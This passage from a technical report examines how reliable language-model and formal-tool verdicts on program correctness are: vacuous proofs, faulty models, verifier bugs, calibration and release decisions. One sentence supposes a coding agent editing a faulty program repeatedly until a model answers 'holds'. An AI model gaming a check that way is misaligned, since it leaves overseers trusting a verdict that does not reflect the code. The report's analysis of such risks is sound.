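Even when the program had to be plausible, the model built a failing one for 11 of the 27 false reports. One of these reports concerned a cURL function that stores a character in a buffer and moves on to the next position. The model wrote a program that called the function twice on a one-byte buffer, and a memory checker confirmed the overflow. In cURL, the callers make sure there is room first, so the overflow in the model's program does not show a bug in cURL.

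The zeros in the last column show that the right context can remove these false alarms. They are less useful for predicting results on new code, because the researchers wrote the extra context by hand to match the known answers. Someone checking new code would have to work out which assumptions matter.

The missing context may lie outside the source code. One EVIDENT warning concerned a branch that can run only if a certain build option is on. The option was off in the Android kernel under test, so the fault was impossible, but a model that read the source without checking the build settings could easily misclassify it as real. Another cURL report was false because it assumed that several threads share data that only one thread uses.

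Supplying the missing code does not always correct the verdict either. Sistla and colleagues' agent judged two pieces of code equivalent because it assumed that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` always return opposite values. It still reasoned wrongly after receiving both definitions.

### Bugs without a written property

A memory checker can recognise an out-of-bounds write in any program, but no comparable tool exists for logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest ones worked best.

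One way to make a suspected logic bug testable is to first write down the rule the code should follow. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this for Python code. According to Anthropic, where some of the team work, the agent infers properties from type annotations, documentation, function names and comments. It then writes tests that try many generated inputs in search of a counterexample. A failing input proves that the code lacks the property the agent wrote down, but the developers may not have intended the code to have that property. If they didn't, the bug report is a false alarm even though the counterexample is reproducible.

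People still have to review the findings to answer that question. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports on a larger review of vulnerabilities of all kinds. Anthropic's model Mythos scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities, including 6,202 that it rated high or critical. Anthropic and six security firms examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed more than 90% as valid, though only about 62% deserved the high or critical rating. The review covered only code that the model had flagged, so it doesn't measure how often the model missed violations.

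## When the formal verdict is the misleading one

Most of the comparisons so far treat a formal verdict, or a label built on one, as the right answer. Certora's missed violations and ImandraX's dependence on a translation are reasons for caution. A formal "holds" means that a specification is true of a model of the program, within the limits the user set for the tool. The verdict can mislead even when every step of the proof is valid, if the specification is too weak, the model differs from the program, or the limits exclude the execution that matters. The tool can also have bugs.

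### Proofs that establish almost nothing

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, describe a function that should return the largest number in a list. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. An `ensures` clause in Dafny states what must be true when a function returns. Written out, the example looks roughly like this:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
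{
    result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
    ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
    result := 0;
}
```

Dafny has to prove that `MaxCorrect` is true when `Max` returns. At that point `result` is 0, and 0 is at least 0, so the proof succeeds for every list. For the list 5, 3, 7, the function returns 0 instead of 7. The verdict "holds" is correct for the specification, but it doesn't show that `Max` returns the largest number.

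A specification that captures the request needs two conditions:

```dafny
result in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= result
```

The first condition alone would allow the function to return 5, and the second alone would allow it to return 100. With both, Dafny rejects `result := 0` because 0 is not in the list.

Vempaty and colleagues separate three questions that a single "verified" figure combines: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. To measure the gap between the first two, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a 2025 pipeline in which a language model writes Dafny code that a compiler then turns into Python.

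| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any `ensures` clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs with an `ensures` clause that uses the specification's definitions | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The last row understates how many proofs are meaningful. A clause such as `ensures r == 2 * x` fixes the result exactly, but it isn't counted because it names no separate definition. The row above is harder to dismiss. It shows that about nine in ten accepted programs specified nothing about their result. The likely reason is the pipeline's prompt. Its worked example had no `ensures` clause, and its test cases were statements that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs.

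Dafny still proved, among other things, that these programs terminate and do not read outside a list. The studies of C code scored language models on the same kinds of property. But a user who took "verified" to mean "correct" would have been wrong about at least 355 of the 1,625 HumanEval programs that Dafny accepted, because those programs failed a stricter set of tests.

The team's system, VCG, rejects any proof that does not refer to the specification. Among Rust programs whose components all had such proofs, 124 of 1,080 failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 on another. These failures could come from weak specifications, or from errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests. The team also tried to test the specifications, partly by checking whether they accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Of 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests, only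 535 passed the full set of checks. Many of the others were probably correct programs whose proofs established too little or relied on wrong assumptions about the inputs.

A proof can also be empty because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a benchmark for autoformalization. A language model had to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) It produced this statement in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs:

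```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol `ℕ` makes `x` a natural number, so the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim has a valid proof. The same claim with 1,000 in place of 51 would also have one.

A program can detect many such cases. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the original proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. A statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, two functions used in optics, prompted the check. Two of its assumptions could not both be true, although a translation back into English had looked faithful. The placeholder check would not catch `MaxCorrect`, because that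 proof does depend on its weak conclusion. A companion check might catch it by looking for statements that a standard one-step method can prove.

### A faulty model of the program

UPPAAL is a model checker for systems in which timing matters. Someone has to build a model of the system from states, transitions and clocks, and UPPAAL analyses that model. In *UPPAAi*, Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) let Claude build, change and explain such models while UPPAAL checked them. UPPAAL's results corrected Claude's predictions in two of the seven case studies.

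Fischer's protocol keeps two processes from using a shared resource at once. A process that finds the resource free has up to 2 time units to write its number into a shared variable. It then waits for more than 2 units and uses the resource only if its number is still there. The UPPAAL model enforces the 2-unit limit with two rules. The first requires the process to move on by then, and the second lets it write only until then. Claude predicted that deleting the first rule would let two processes in together, but UPPAAL proved that it would not. Without that rule, a process that stays too long can no longer write and gets stuck, which breaks other properties but not this one.

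A smaller change does break the protocol. If a process may go ahead after waiting 2 units or more, instead of strictly more than 2, UPPAAL finds a violation in six steps:

1. At time 0, processes A and B both find the resource free, which accounts for two steps.
2. A writes its number at once.
3. At time 2, A sees its own number and goes ahead.
4. Still at time 2, B uses its last permitted moment to write its number.
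5. At time 4, B sees its own number and goes ahead while A is still using the resource.

Random simulation rarely hits the single instant at which this can happen.

In the other case, Claude modelled a network that sends urgent messages at scheduled times, to check whether they still arrive by their deadline when the devices' clocks disagree. For clock errors of up to 3 ticks, Claude predicted a 1 in 64 chance of a late message. UPPAAL's statistical engine estimated the chance from random runs at between 2.7% and 3.8%. An exhaustive check then found a second failing combination of clock errors that Claude had overlooked, so the chance is 2 in 64, or 3.1%.

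Here UPPAAL was right and Claude was wrong, but the same session also produced misleading output from UPPAAL. Three statistical results contradicted either exhaustive verdicts or predictions, and each time the fault was in a variant of the system model that Claude had written for the statistical engine. In one variant, an event that should have occurred at random never did, and in another, a random choice was biased. UPPAAL had analysed the variants as written. The errors came to light because there was another result to compare with, and someone who had run only the statistical engine would have had a precise figure for the wrong system.

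A misleading verdict is even harder to notice when both timing models look reasonable. One of the schedules tolerates errors of up to 2 ticks if each device's clock is off by a steady amount. But if every event gets its own independent timing error, UPPAAL reports a missed deadline even with perfect clocks. This second model allows a device to be early for one event and late for the next, which cannot happen with a steadily wrong clock. UPPAAL cannot determine which kind of clock the network has.

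Dolog and colleagues recommend trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken model. They tested this on a model of a conveyor belt that pushes black boxes off to one side. The corrected model has a separate timer for each black box. When they reduced it to a single timer, a second box restarted the timer before the first had reached the pusher, and UPPAAL reported that the sorting property no longer held. The earlier "holds" verdict had therefore depended on the separate timers. These are the developers' accounts of single sessions with their own tool, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

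Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification firm Runtime Verification, report that in a benchmark based on real distributed systems, formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual code. Asked to model how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent, Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper. The result passed every check on its form but had little to do with etcd, so a proof about it would have applied to the paper's specification rather than to etcd's code.

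### Two tools, opposite rankings

Results from formal tools can also conflict with evidence from running the program. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) compared 7,223 C++ programs written by three open-weight language models with 1,695 written by people for the same programming-contest tasks. They used sanitizers, which detect faults while a program runs on test inputs, and ESBMC, a bounded model checker.

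| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers: violations among programs that compile | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC: violations among programs it could decide | 56.9% | 60.1% |

After adjusting for differences between tasks and for how many tests each program passed, the odds of a sanitizer violation were 2.15 times as high for AI-written code, but the odds of an ESBMC violation were a quarter lower.

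Much of the contradiction comes from the inputs. The sanitizers see only the public test cases, whereas ESBMC considers every value that a variable's type allows, including values the task rules out. One AI-written program contains these lines:

```cpp
int n, c;
cin >> n >> c;
vector<int> x(n);
/* ... */
for (int d = 0; d < n - 1; ++d)
```

ESBMC reported an overflow in `n - 1` when `n` is −2,147,483,648, the smallest value an `int` can hold. Mahmud and colleagues present this as a fault that the other tools missed, though they acknowledge that the task excludes such an input. The report is probably a false alarm even if that input is allowed. The third line tries to create a list with a negative number of entries, so the C++ standard library throws an error that stops the program before it reaches the loop. ESBMC uses its own simplified version of the library, which may not check for this.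 Arithmetic overflows make up 1,261 of ESBMC's 2,058 "violated" verdicts.

ESBMC also missed real violations. Another program repeatedly subtracts from `n` its smallest divisor greater than 1 and counts the steps in an `int`. For an even `n` that divisor is always 2, so an `n` of 10 billion takes 5 billion steps, and the counter overflows after about 2.1 billion. The sanitizers detected this on three of eight test cases. ESBMC returned "SUCCESS" because it checked only ten passes of each loop and was configured not to report that it had stopped early. A limit of eight passes on `clear_first` causes the same problem.

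ESBMC gave "SUCCESS" verdicts to 882 programs that ran at least one test, but the sanitizers had caught a violation in 99 (11%) of them. Some of the 99 may involve division by zero, which Mahmud and colleagues had configured ESBMC to ignore. Raising the loop limit does not easily fix the missed violations, since ESBMC decided fewer programs and found fewer violations in a supplementary run with 20 passes and twice the time.

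The two rankings also cover different programs. ESBMC reached a verdict on 59% of the human programs but only 33% to 39% of each model's. Before the team edited the code, ESBMC could not read 90% of the human programs, mostly because of one header line that contest programmers like to use.

The sanitizer result is better evidence about faults on realistic inputs, because each reported violation happened in an actual run. It doesn't cover inputs outside the tests. The choice of tool therefore determines which of a language model's answers count as errors. If ESBMC supplied the ground truth, a model that called the `n - 1` program safe would be scored as missing a violation. ESBMC is the only source of labels for FormAI and FormAI-v2, two large collections of AI-written C programs.

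### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs, and the dangerous bugs make a verifier miss a violation, which is called a missed alarm. Regehr and Livinskii, in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* (2024), explain why these bugs are hard to find. They studied Alive2, which compares a function before and after the LLVM compiler has optimised it and tries to prove the change correct. False alarms are easy to investigate because each one produces an error message that engineers can inspect. Finding a missed alarm requires an optimisation already known to be wrong, and LLVM seldom makes one.

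They therefore created wrong ones. A program generated a random function, changed it slightly, and ran both versions, keeping the pair only if the results differed. Alive2 should reject every such pair. A second source was Minotaur, a tool that searches for more efficient versions of code and uses Alive2 to check each candidate. Most candidates are wrong, so Alive2 has many chances to accept one by mistake, and such a mistake should eventually cause a failed test in a program compiled with Minotaur.

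Regehr and Livinskii summarize what the two searches found as "Not much!" This is good evidence that the parts of Alive2 the searches tested have few bugs of this kind. They suspect that any remaining ones are in features that neither method tested much.

The code that a verified program runs on can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes attacking a verified implementation of the compression library zlib with generated inputs. The attack exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs to run.

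### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem published machine-checked proofs that Claude had written about 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source code on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In outline, each theorem has this form:

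```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled program, running on the modelled
    RISC-V processor and Linux system, exits normally,
    without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

A fuzz test tries millions or billions of inputs, while the theorem covers every possible input below 64 MB, and the number of those inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The proofs are about compiled machine code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them, and no language model has to translate the source into a formal language. But the machine code is for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 chips in most servers and PCs. The theorem does not apply to the same library compiled for x86, because that is a different program. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for an x86 program running under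 Linux, and describes x86 as notably harder to model.

The proofs' stated limits exclude much that a deployer may care about. The proofs do not cover larger inputs, or library functions that no chosen entry point reaches. They assume that the models of the processor and Linux are correct. They also do not show that a library's results are correct, so an image decoder could return the wrong picture for every file and still satisfy its theorem.

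Anthropic reports that the work also uncovered bugs that had escaped detection for years. Trying to prove a property can expose a fault that review misses, because the proof cannot be completed until every case works. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) quotes the software company Category Labs as saying that leading models often overlooked bugs when they reviewed its C++ code and found them when they had to construct proofs about it.

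The proofs in Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, come to about 750,000 lines for each entry point, far more than anyone will read. Nobody needs to read them, because a proof checker checks them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, since the checker rejects it and the model tries again. The model's past record therefore has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

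The record still matters for the choice of theorem. Anthropic and Theorem had an advantage here because "does not crash" means much the same for every library, so people can review one general statement carefully and reuse it 239 times. Proving that each library computes the right result would take a separate specification for each one, and the evidence on how well models write those is mixed. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a Lean benchmark. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of graduate-level mathematics in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

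### What "verified" conveys

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants to drop the phrase "formally verified software" and say instead which properties of which program someone has proved. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but objects that readers cannot easily check what a proof claims. Anybody can reproduce the failure in a bug report, whereas a single mistake in the definitions, the machine model or the prover can invalidate a proof. When proofs took experts years, the researchers' reputations and their peers' scrutiny gave some assurance that the theorem was worth proving. Keles thinks AI has made proofs too plentiful for that to work.

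The Ethereum Foundation raised a similar concern about SP1 Hypercube, a system from the company Succinct that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Formal verification had established strong security properties for parts of the system. The foundation then described further gaps, which researchers had recently found and disclosed to Succinct, and recommended clearer ways to communicate such results.

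Others think the word can mean more if people put work into the specification. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* concedes that perfection is impossible but argues that formal verification can come very close if the definition of correctness rules out anything a user would consider a bug. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof of correctness to handwritten code. Tolmach and Klaus point to seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C that has been proven to do exactly what its specification requires on every input. They call the backlash against AI-written proofs "half right" because its real target is proofs about models and specifications that nobody has reviewed.

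How much reviewing that takes depends on the theorem. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that people spent most of their effort on the statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds. A reviewer may have to read a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

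The two camps disagree more about how readers will interpret a claim of proof than about what a proof establishes. Anthropic writes in its summary that Claude "formally proved security properties in the compiled code" of the libraries, which is the form Keles asks for. In Smith's headline, the proofs "verify" the libraries themselves, and a reader could easily take that to include the pictures the image decoder produces.

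## From a verdict to a deployment decision

Someone who receives a verdict on a program still has to decide whether to release it, change it or hold it back for more checks. That decision depends on how serious each kind of error would be, how often faults occur in the code, and how often the model makes each kind of error on similar code. The studies of language models measure only the model's error rates, and only on their own test programs.

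### What each error costs

A missed violation puts a defect into use, and the team tends to stop looking for it because they have been told the property holds. The damage depends on the setting. The operator of a web service can often repair a fault within hours, but developers can change a deployed smart contract's code only if they designed it to allow upgrades.

A false alarm delays a release while someone investigates. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, write that false alarms "only incur additional review cost", but their repair experiment shows that false alarms can have worse consequences. They took 6,000 short Python programs from each of three models, flagged those that a confidence score rated as probably insecure, and had the model try to repair them. A program counted as secure if it passed its functional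 tests and withstood a test attack.

With GPT-4o-mini, the share of secure programs fell from 6.9% to 3.7% after repair. The model had wrongly flagged at least about 190 secure programs, and its repairs made them insecure. Qwen3-Coder-Next did the same to at least 200, while the share for Gemini 2.0 Flash did not change. At most 2.4% of the flagged programs became secure after repair.

### A thousand programs

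The error rates that Bayer and colleagues measured on C code show what a team might expect from a model. Suppose that the team asks about 1,000 programs and that 200 of them violate the property, the same proportion as in the SV-COMP material before the researchers balanced it. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.3% of the properties that hold and 92.0% of those that can be violated:

```
correct "holds":      98.3% of 800  =  786
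missed violations:     8.0% of 200  =   16
all "holds":                           802      16 / 802 = 2% wrong
```

The table adds Mistral Large 3 and a second case, in which only 10 of the 1,000 programs are faulty.

| Faulty programs | Model | Verdicts of "holds" | Wrong | Verdicts of "violated" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 802 | 16 (2%) | 198 | 14 (7%) |
| 200 | Mistral Large 3 | 882 | 100 (11%) | 118 | 18 (15%) |
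| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 974 | 1 (0.1%) | 26 | 17 (65%) |
| 10 | Mistral Large 3 | 973 | 5 (0.5%) | 27 | 22 (81%) |

When faults are rare, even the best model in the study raises mostly false alarms, and developers may learn to ignore them. If developers ignored a third of Opus's correct alarms, the share of violations that reach users would rise from 8% to 39% with no change in the model's accuracy.

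All these figures assume that the benchmark's error rates apply to the team's own code, which may not be true, because the rates differ even within the benchmark. If 200 of 1,000 programs are faulty and the error rates are those for programs of more than 100 lines, 4% of Opus's "holds" verdicts would be wrong, and 18% of Mistral's. A "holds" verdict from Mistral would therefore lower the chance that a long program is faulty only from 20% to 18%.

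The rates also do not apply if a developer or a coding agent keeps editing a faulty program until the model answers "holds". If the model misses the fault 8% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one wrong "holds" in four attempts is 28%.

### Similar accuracy, different errors

Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on properties that hold and on those that can be violated, hides these differences. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, two other models in the study, have almost the same balanced accuracy, at 91.9% and 91.4%. Their errors on 1,000 programs would be quite different:

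| | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 faulty: missed violations | 28 | 18 |
| 200 faulty: false alarms | 18 | 65 |
| 10 faulty: missed violations | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 10 faulty: false alarms | 23 | 80 |

With 200 faulty programs, GPT-OSS 120B misses about 9 fewer violations but raises 46 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a missed violation does more harm than about five false alarms. With 10 faulty programs, it misses 0.5 fewer violations on average and raises 57 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed violation does more harm than about 120 false alarms.

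The decision to release a program has a similar break-even point. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive it for a model that gains one point for a right answer, loses a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it abstains. Applied to a release, the rule is:

```
release if   probability that the property holds  >  R / (1 + R)

R = loss from releasing a faulty program / gain from releasing a sound one
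```

The 94% threshold for "terminates" in SV-COMP corresponds to R = 16. If 200 of 1,000 programs are faulty, Opus's "holds" verdicts are right 98% of the time, which justifies a release only if R is below about 49. If only 10 are faulty, the limit on R rises to about 1,200, or about 560 with Opus's error rates on long programs. R may well be higher than any of these values for a contract that holds customers' money.

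### What "confidently" means in the evidence

Most of the experiments recorded a verdict but no probability, and GPT-5 hardly ever answered "unknown" when it had the choice. In these experiments, "confidently wrong" means that a model gave a wrong answer without reservation. Such an answer doesn't show whether the model would have put its chance of being right at 60% or 99%.

A stated probability is useful for a release decision if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the groups' sizes. For example:

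```
stated confidence    answers    right       gap
90%                  60         45 (75%)    0.15
60%                  40         24 (60%)    0

ECE = 0.6 x 0.15 + 0.4 x 0 = 0.09
```

Scores can have a perfect ECE of 0 without being useful. If 80% of the programs in a collection are safe, a model that gives every program an 80% chance of being safe has an ECE of 0, but its scores do not help anyone find the unsafe 20%.

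Siddiq and colleagues measured calibration on 12,000 programs from each of three models, written for 100 security-sensitive tasks. After writing a program, the model estimated how likely it was to be secure, in response to a separate request.

| Model | Secure programs | ECE, all programs | ECE, working programs only | Insecure but rated at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.0% | 0.46 | 0.29 | 33.9% |
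| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.8% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6.2% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 38.3% |

All three models were overconfident, but the figures for all programs exaggerate by how much. The prompt told the models to assume that each program passed its functional tests, while the scoring counted every program that failed them as insecure. The figures for programs that passed the tests avoid this mismatch. The paper also gives a second, unexplained set of values (0.41, 0.16 and 0.24) for what appears to be the same measurement on all programs, so the order of the models is more reliable than the exact numbers.

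The last column gives the share of all programs that would be both insecure and released if a team released every program rated at least 80% secure. For GPT-4o-mini, that share is 33.9%. Only 14.0% of its programs were secure, so even if all of those were released too, at least 71% of the released programs would be insecure. The corresponding minimum is 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen. Siddiq and colleagues put the GPT-4o-mini figure at about 33%, apparently because they read the share of all programs as a share of the highly rated ones.

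Calibration was worse when the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in real software projects. The ECE was about 0.7 for all three, and still about 0.5 among the repairs that compiled.

These results come from models that are now old, on code they had written themselves, with test attacks instead of proofs as the ground truth. Some newer models are much better calibrated on general questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that random guessing with 25% confidence would score, and the recent Gemini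 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. Because scores varied so widely and none of the questions concerned code, a team would have to test its own model on verification tasks.

### Better numbers in the same order

In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 13 ways of measuring how sure a model is of its verdict on existing code. They trained seven small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters each, to label C functions from two open-source projects as vulnerable or clean. Only 60% to 64% of the models' labels were right, and the labels do not refer to a precisely stated property.

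The team wanted to know whether a system could accept the most confident labels and leave the rest to a person. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's scores to match its accuracy on a separate set of examples, did little to help. For the model CodeBERT, it cut the expected calibration error of one score from 0.13 to 0.02, but the accuracy of the accepted labels, averaged over all possible cut-offs, stayed at about 75%.

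Recalibration normally keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change which function a model rates highest. Suppose that a model gives a faulty function a 95% chance of being clean and a clean one 90%, and that recalibration lowers these to 70% and 65%. The scores are now more accurate, but a team that accepts only the top-rated function still accepts the faulty one. A team with a fixed threshold of 94% does benefit, because it now accepts neither. *When to Answer and When to Defer* (2026) likewise finds that calibrated scores from code models do not reliably separate trustworthy predictions from the rest.

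Even a model with useful confidence estimates may not act on them. Wang and colleagues told models that a wrong answer would lose them between 0.1 and 100 points and that they could abstain. The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. The researchers then applied the break-even rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 points or more, this improved the scores of all ten models listed, but every score stayed below the zero a model would have earned by never answering. A team should therefore ask the model for probabilities, check them against known answers, and then apply the threshold itself.

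### Which claims can rest on a model's word

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) ranks verification methods by where the condition they check comes from and by what a positive result guarantees. Most of the examples in this table are additions to Yin's scale.

| Level | Basis of the result | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own statement | None | A bare verdict of "holds" |
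| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or the code | The code matches the rules | A search for calls to forbidden functions |
| L2 | An independent fact, such as the result of a run | The cases examined are correct | A test suite with known answers |
| L3 | An encoding that a program can decide | Complete for one property | A solver's proof that no write leaves an array |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole class of properties | Complete for that class | The Rust compiler's checks on references to memory |
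| L5 | A universal verifier | Complete for any property | Impossible |

Agreement from a second language model does not raise a verdict above L0, because the two models may make the same mistakes. The level also depends on the claim. If a model writes a specification and a proof checker accepts the proof, the claim that the theorem is true can be at L4 while the claim that the program does what its users want stays at L0.

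One failing run, which is L2 evidence on Yin's scale, is enough for a verdict of "violated", but "holds" requires evidence at L3 or above, so it depends on a verifier reaching an answer. The scale is one author's proposal, and no one has yet tested whether other people would assign the same levels.

Before choosing a level, someone has to decide whether a program can check the requirement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can make that decision for rules that AI agents have to follow. A program can check whether a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three business days by comparing two dates, but deciding whether the conflict was "material" takes judgment. If a model wrongly treats the second question as checkable by a program, violations go undetected, while the opposite mistake only adds an unnecessary request to a model.

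When four models classified rules as checkable or needing judgment, they agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed on regulatory text. On the 73 rules of a deployed credit agent, they tended to make the more dangerous mistake together, calling a rule checkable when it needs judgment. GPT-4o did this for 71% of the agent's rules that need judgment, compared with only 1% of such rules in regulatory text. When all four models called one of the agent's rules checkable, they were wrong 17% of the time.

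One of these rules forbids the agent to set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program can't verify consent by reading that field, even though the rule sounds mechanical, because the agent fills in the field itself. Rhodes's system rejects such checks and sends the rule to a judge whenever a check crashes or lacks the data it needs. The study did not cover properties of programs, and most of its reference answers are approximations. The same problem exists in code, though, for example when a requirement says that only authorised users may call a function and the program relies on the caller to state who is authorised.

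Taken with the error rates, these distinctions suggest the following rules for a deployer:

| Decision | Sufficient basis |
|---|---|
| Which code to examine first | A model's bare verdict |
| Whether to change or reject a program | A counterexample that starts from a state the program can reach |
| Whether to release a program whose faults would be cheap and easy to reverse | A model's "holds", if its accuracy on similar code is above the break-even point |
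| Whether to release a program whose faults would be serious | A proof, once a person has compared the specification with the requirement and the analysed code with the code to be released |
| Whether a program meets a requirement that nobody can specify formally | A person's judgment, with the model's findings as leads |

A counterexample to termination also needs evidence that the execution never ends. Dismissing a tool's warning means judging that the property holds, so it needs the same support as any other verdict of "holds".

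A team should treat the answer as "unknown" if the model's response is cut off, if repeated runs disagree, if the verdict depends on code the model has not seen, or if the program is much longer than those used to measure the model's accuracy. Yin advises deployers to decide in advance what happens in such cases. If the possible fault is serious, the safe default is to hold the program back until someone has examined it.

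### When no tool returns an answer

Requiring a proof before every deployment would block many sound programs, because verifiers often fail to reach a verdict. UAutomizer reached none on about a third of the tasks in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), the paper on NLForge. When a verifier can't decide, the realistic alternative to a model's verdict is usually to release the program based on tests and human review alone.

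For data-structure programs, a model's verdicts could help where a verifier reaches none. The verifier CPAchecker left 246 of these programs undecided, and 91 of them (37%) contain a violation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working through NLForge, missed only four violations across all the data-structure programs, so it found at least 87 of the 91. If it found 87 and raised false alarms on the undecided safe programs at its usual rate of 44%, about 4% of its "holds" verdicts on the undecided programs would be wrong. By comparison, if the team released all the undecided programs unchecked, 37% of them would contain a violation. About 44% of the model's alarms on the undecided programs would be false.

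The true figures could be worse, because programs that a verifier cannot decide may also be harder for a model, and the false-alarm rate on this subset is an assumption. Even a 4% risk may be far too high for the program in question. But the verdicts would still help a team with limited review time by separating the undecided programs into a group with few faults and a group with many.

The team should label such a verdict as a model's output, so that nobody later mistakes it for a proof. It can also try to turn each alarm into a failing test, or use the verifier to check something easier, such as whether the property holds for inputs up to a certain size. For some properties, the program can prevent the violation as it runs. For example, it can check the position before each write to an array and stop if the position is out of range. It may stop at an awkward moment, but it cannot overwrite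 the memory next to the array.
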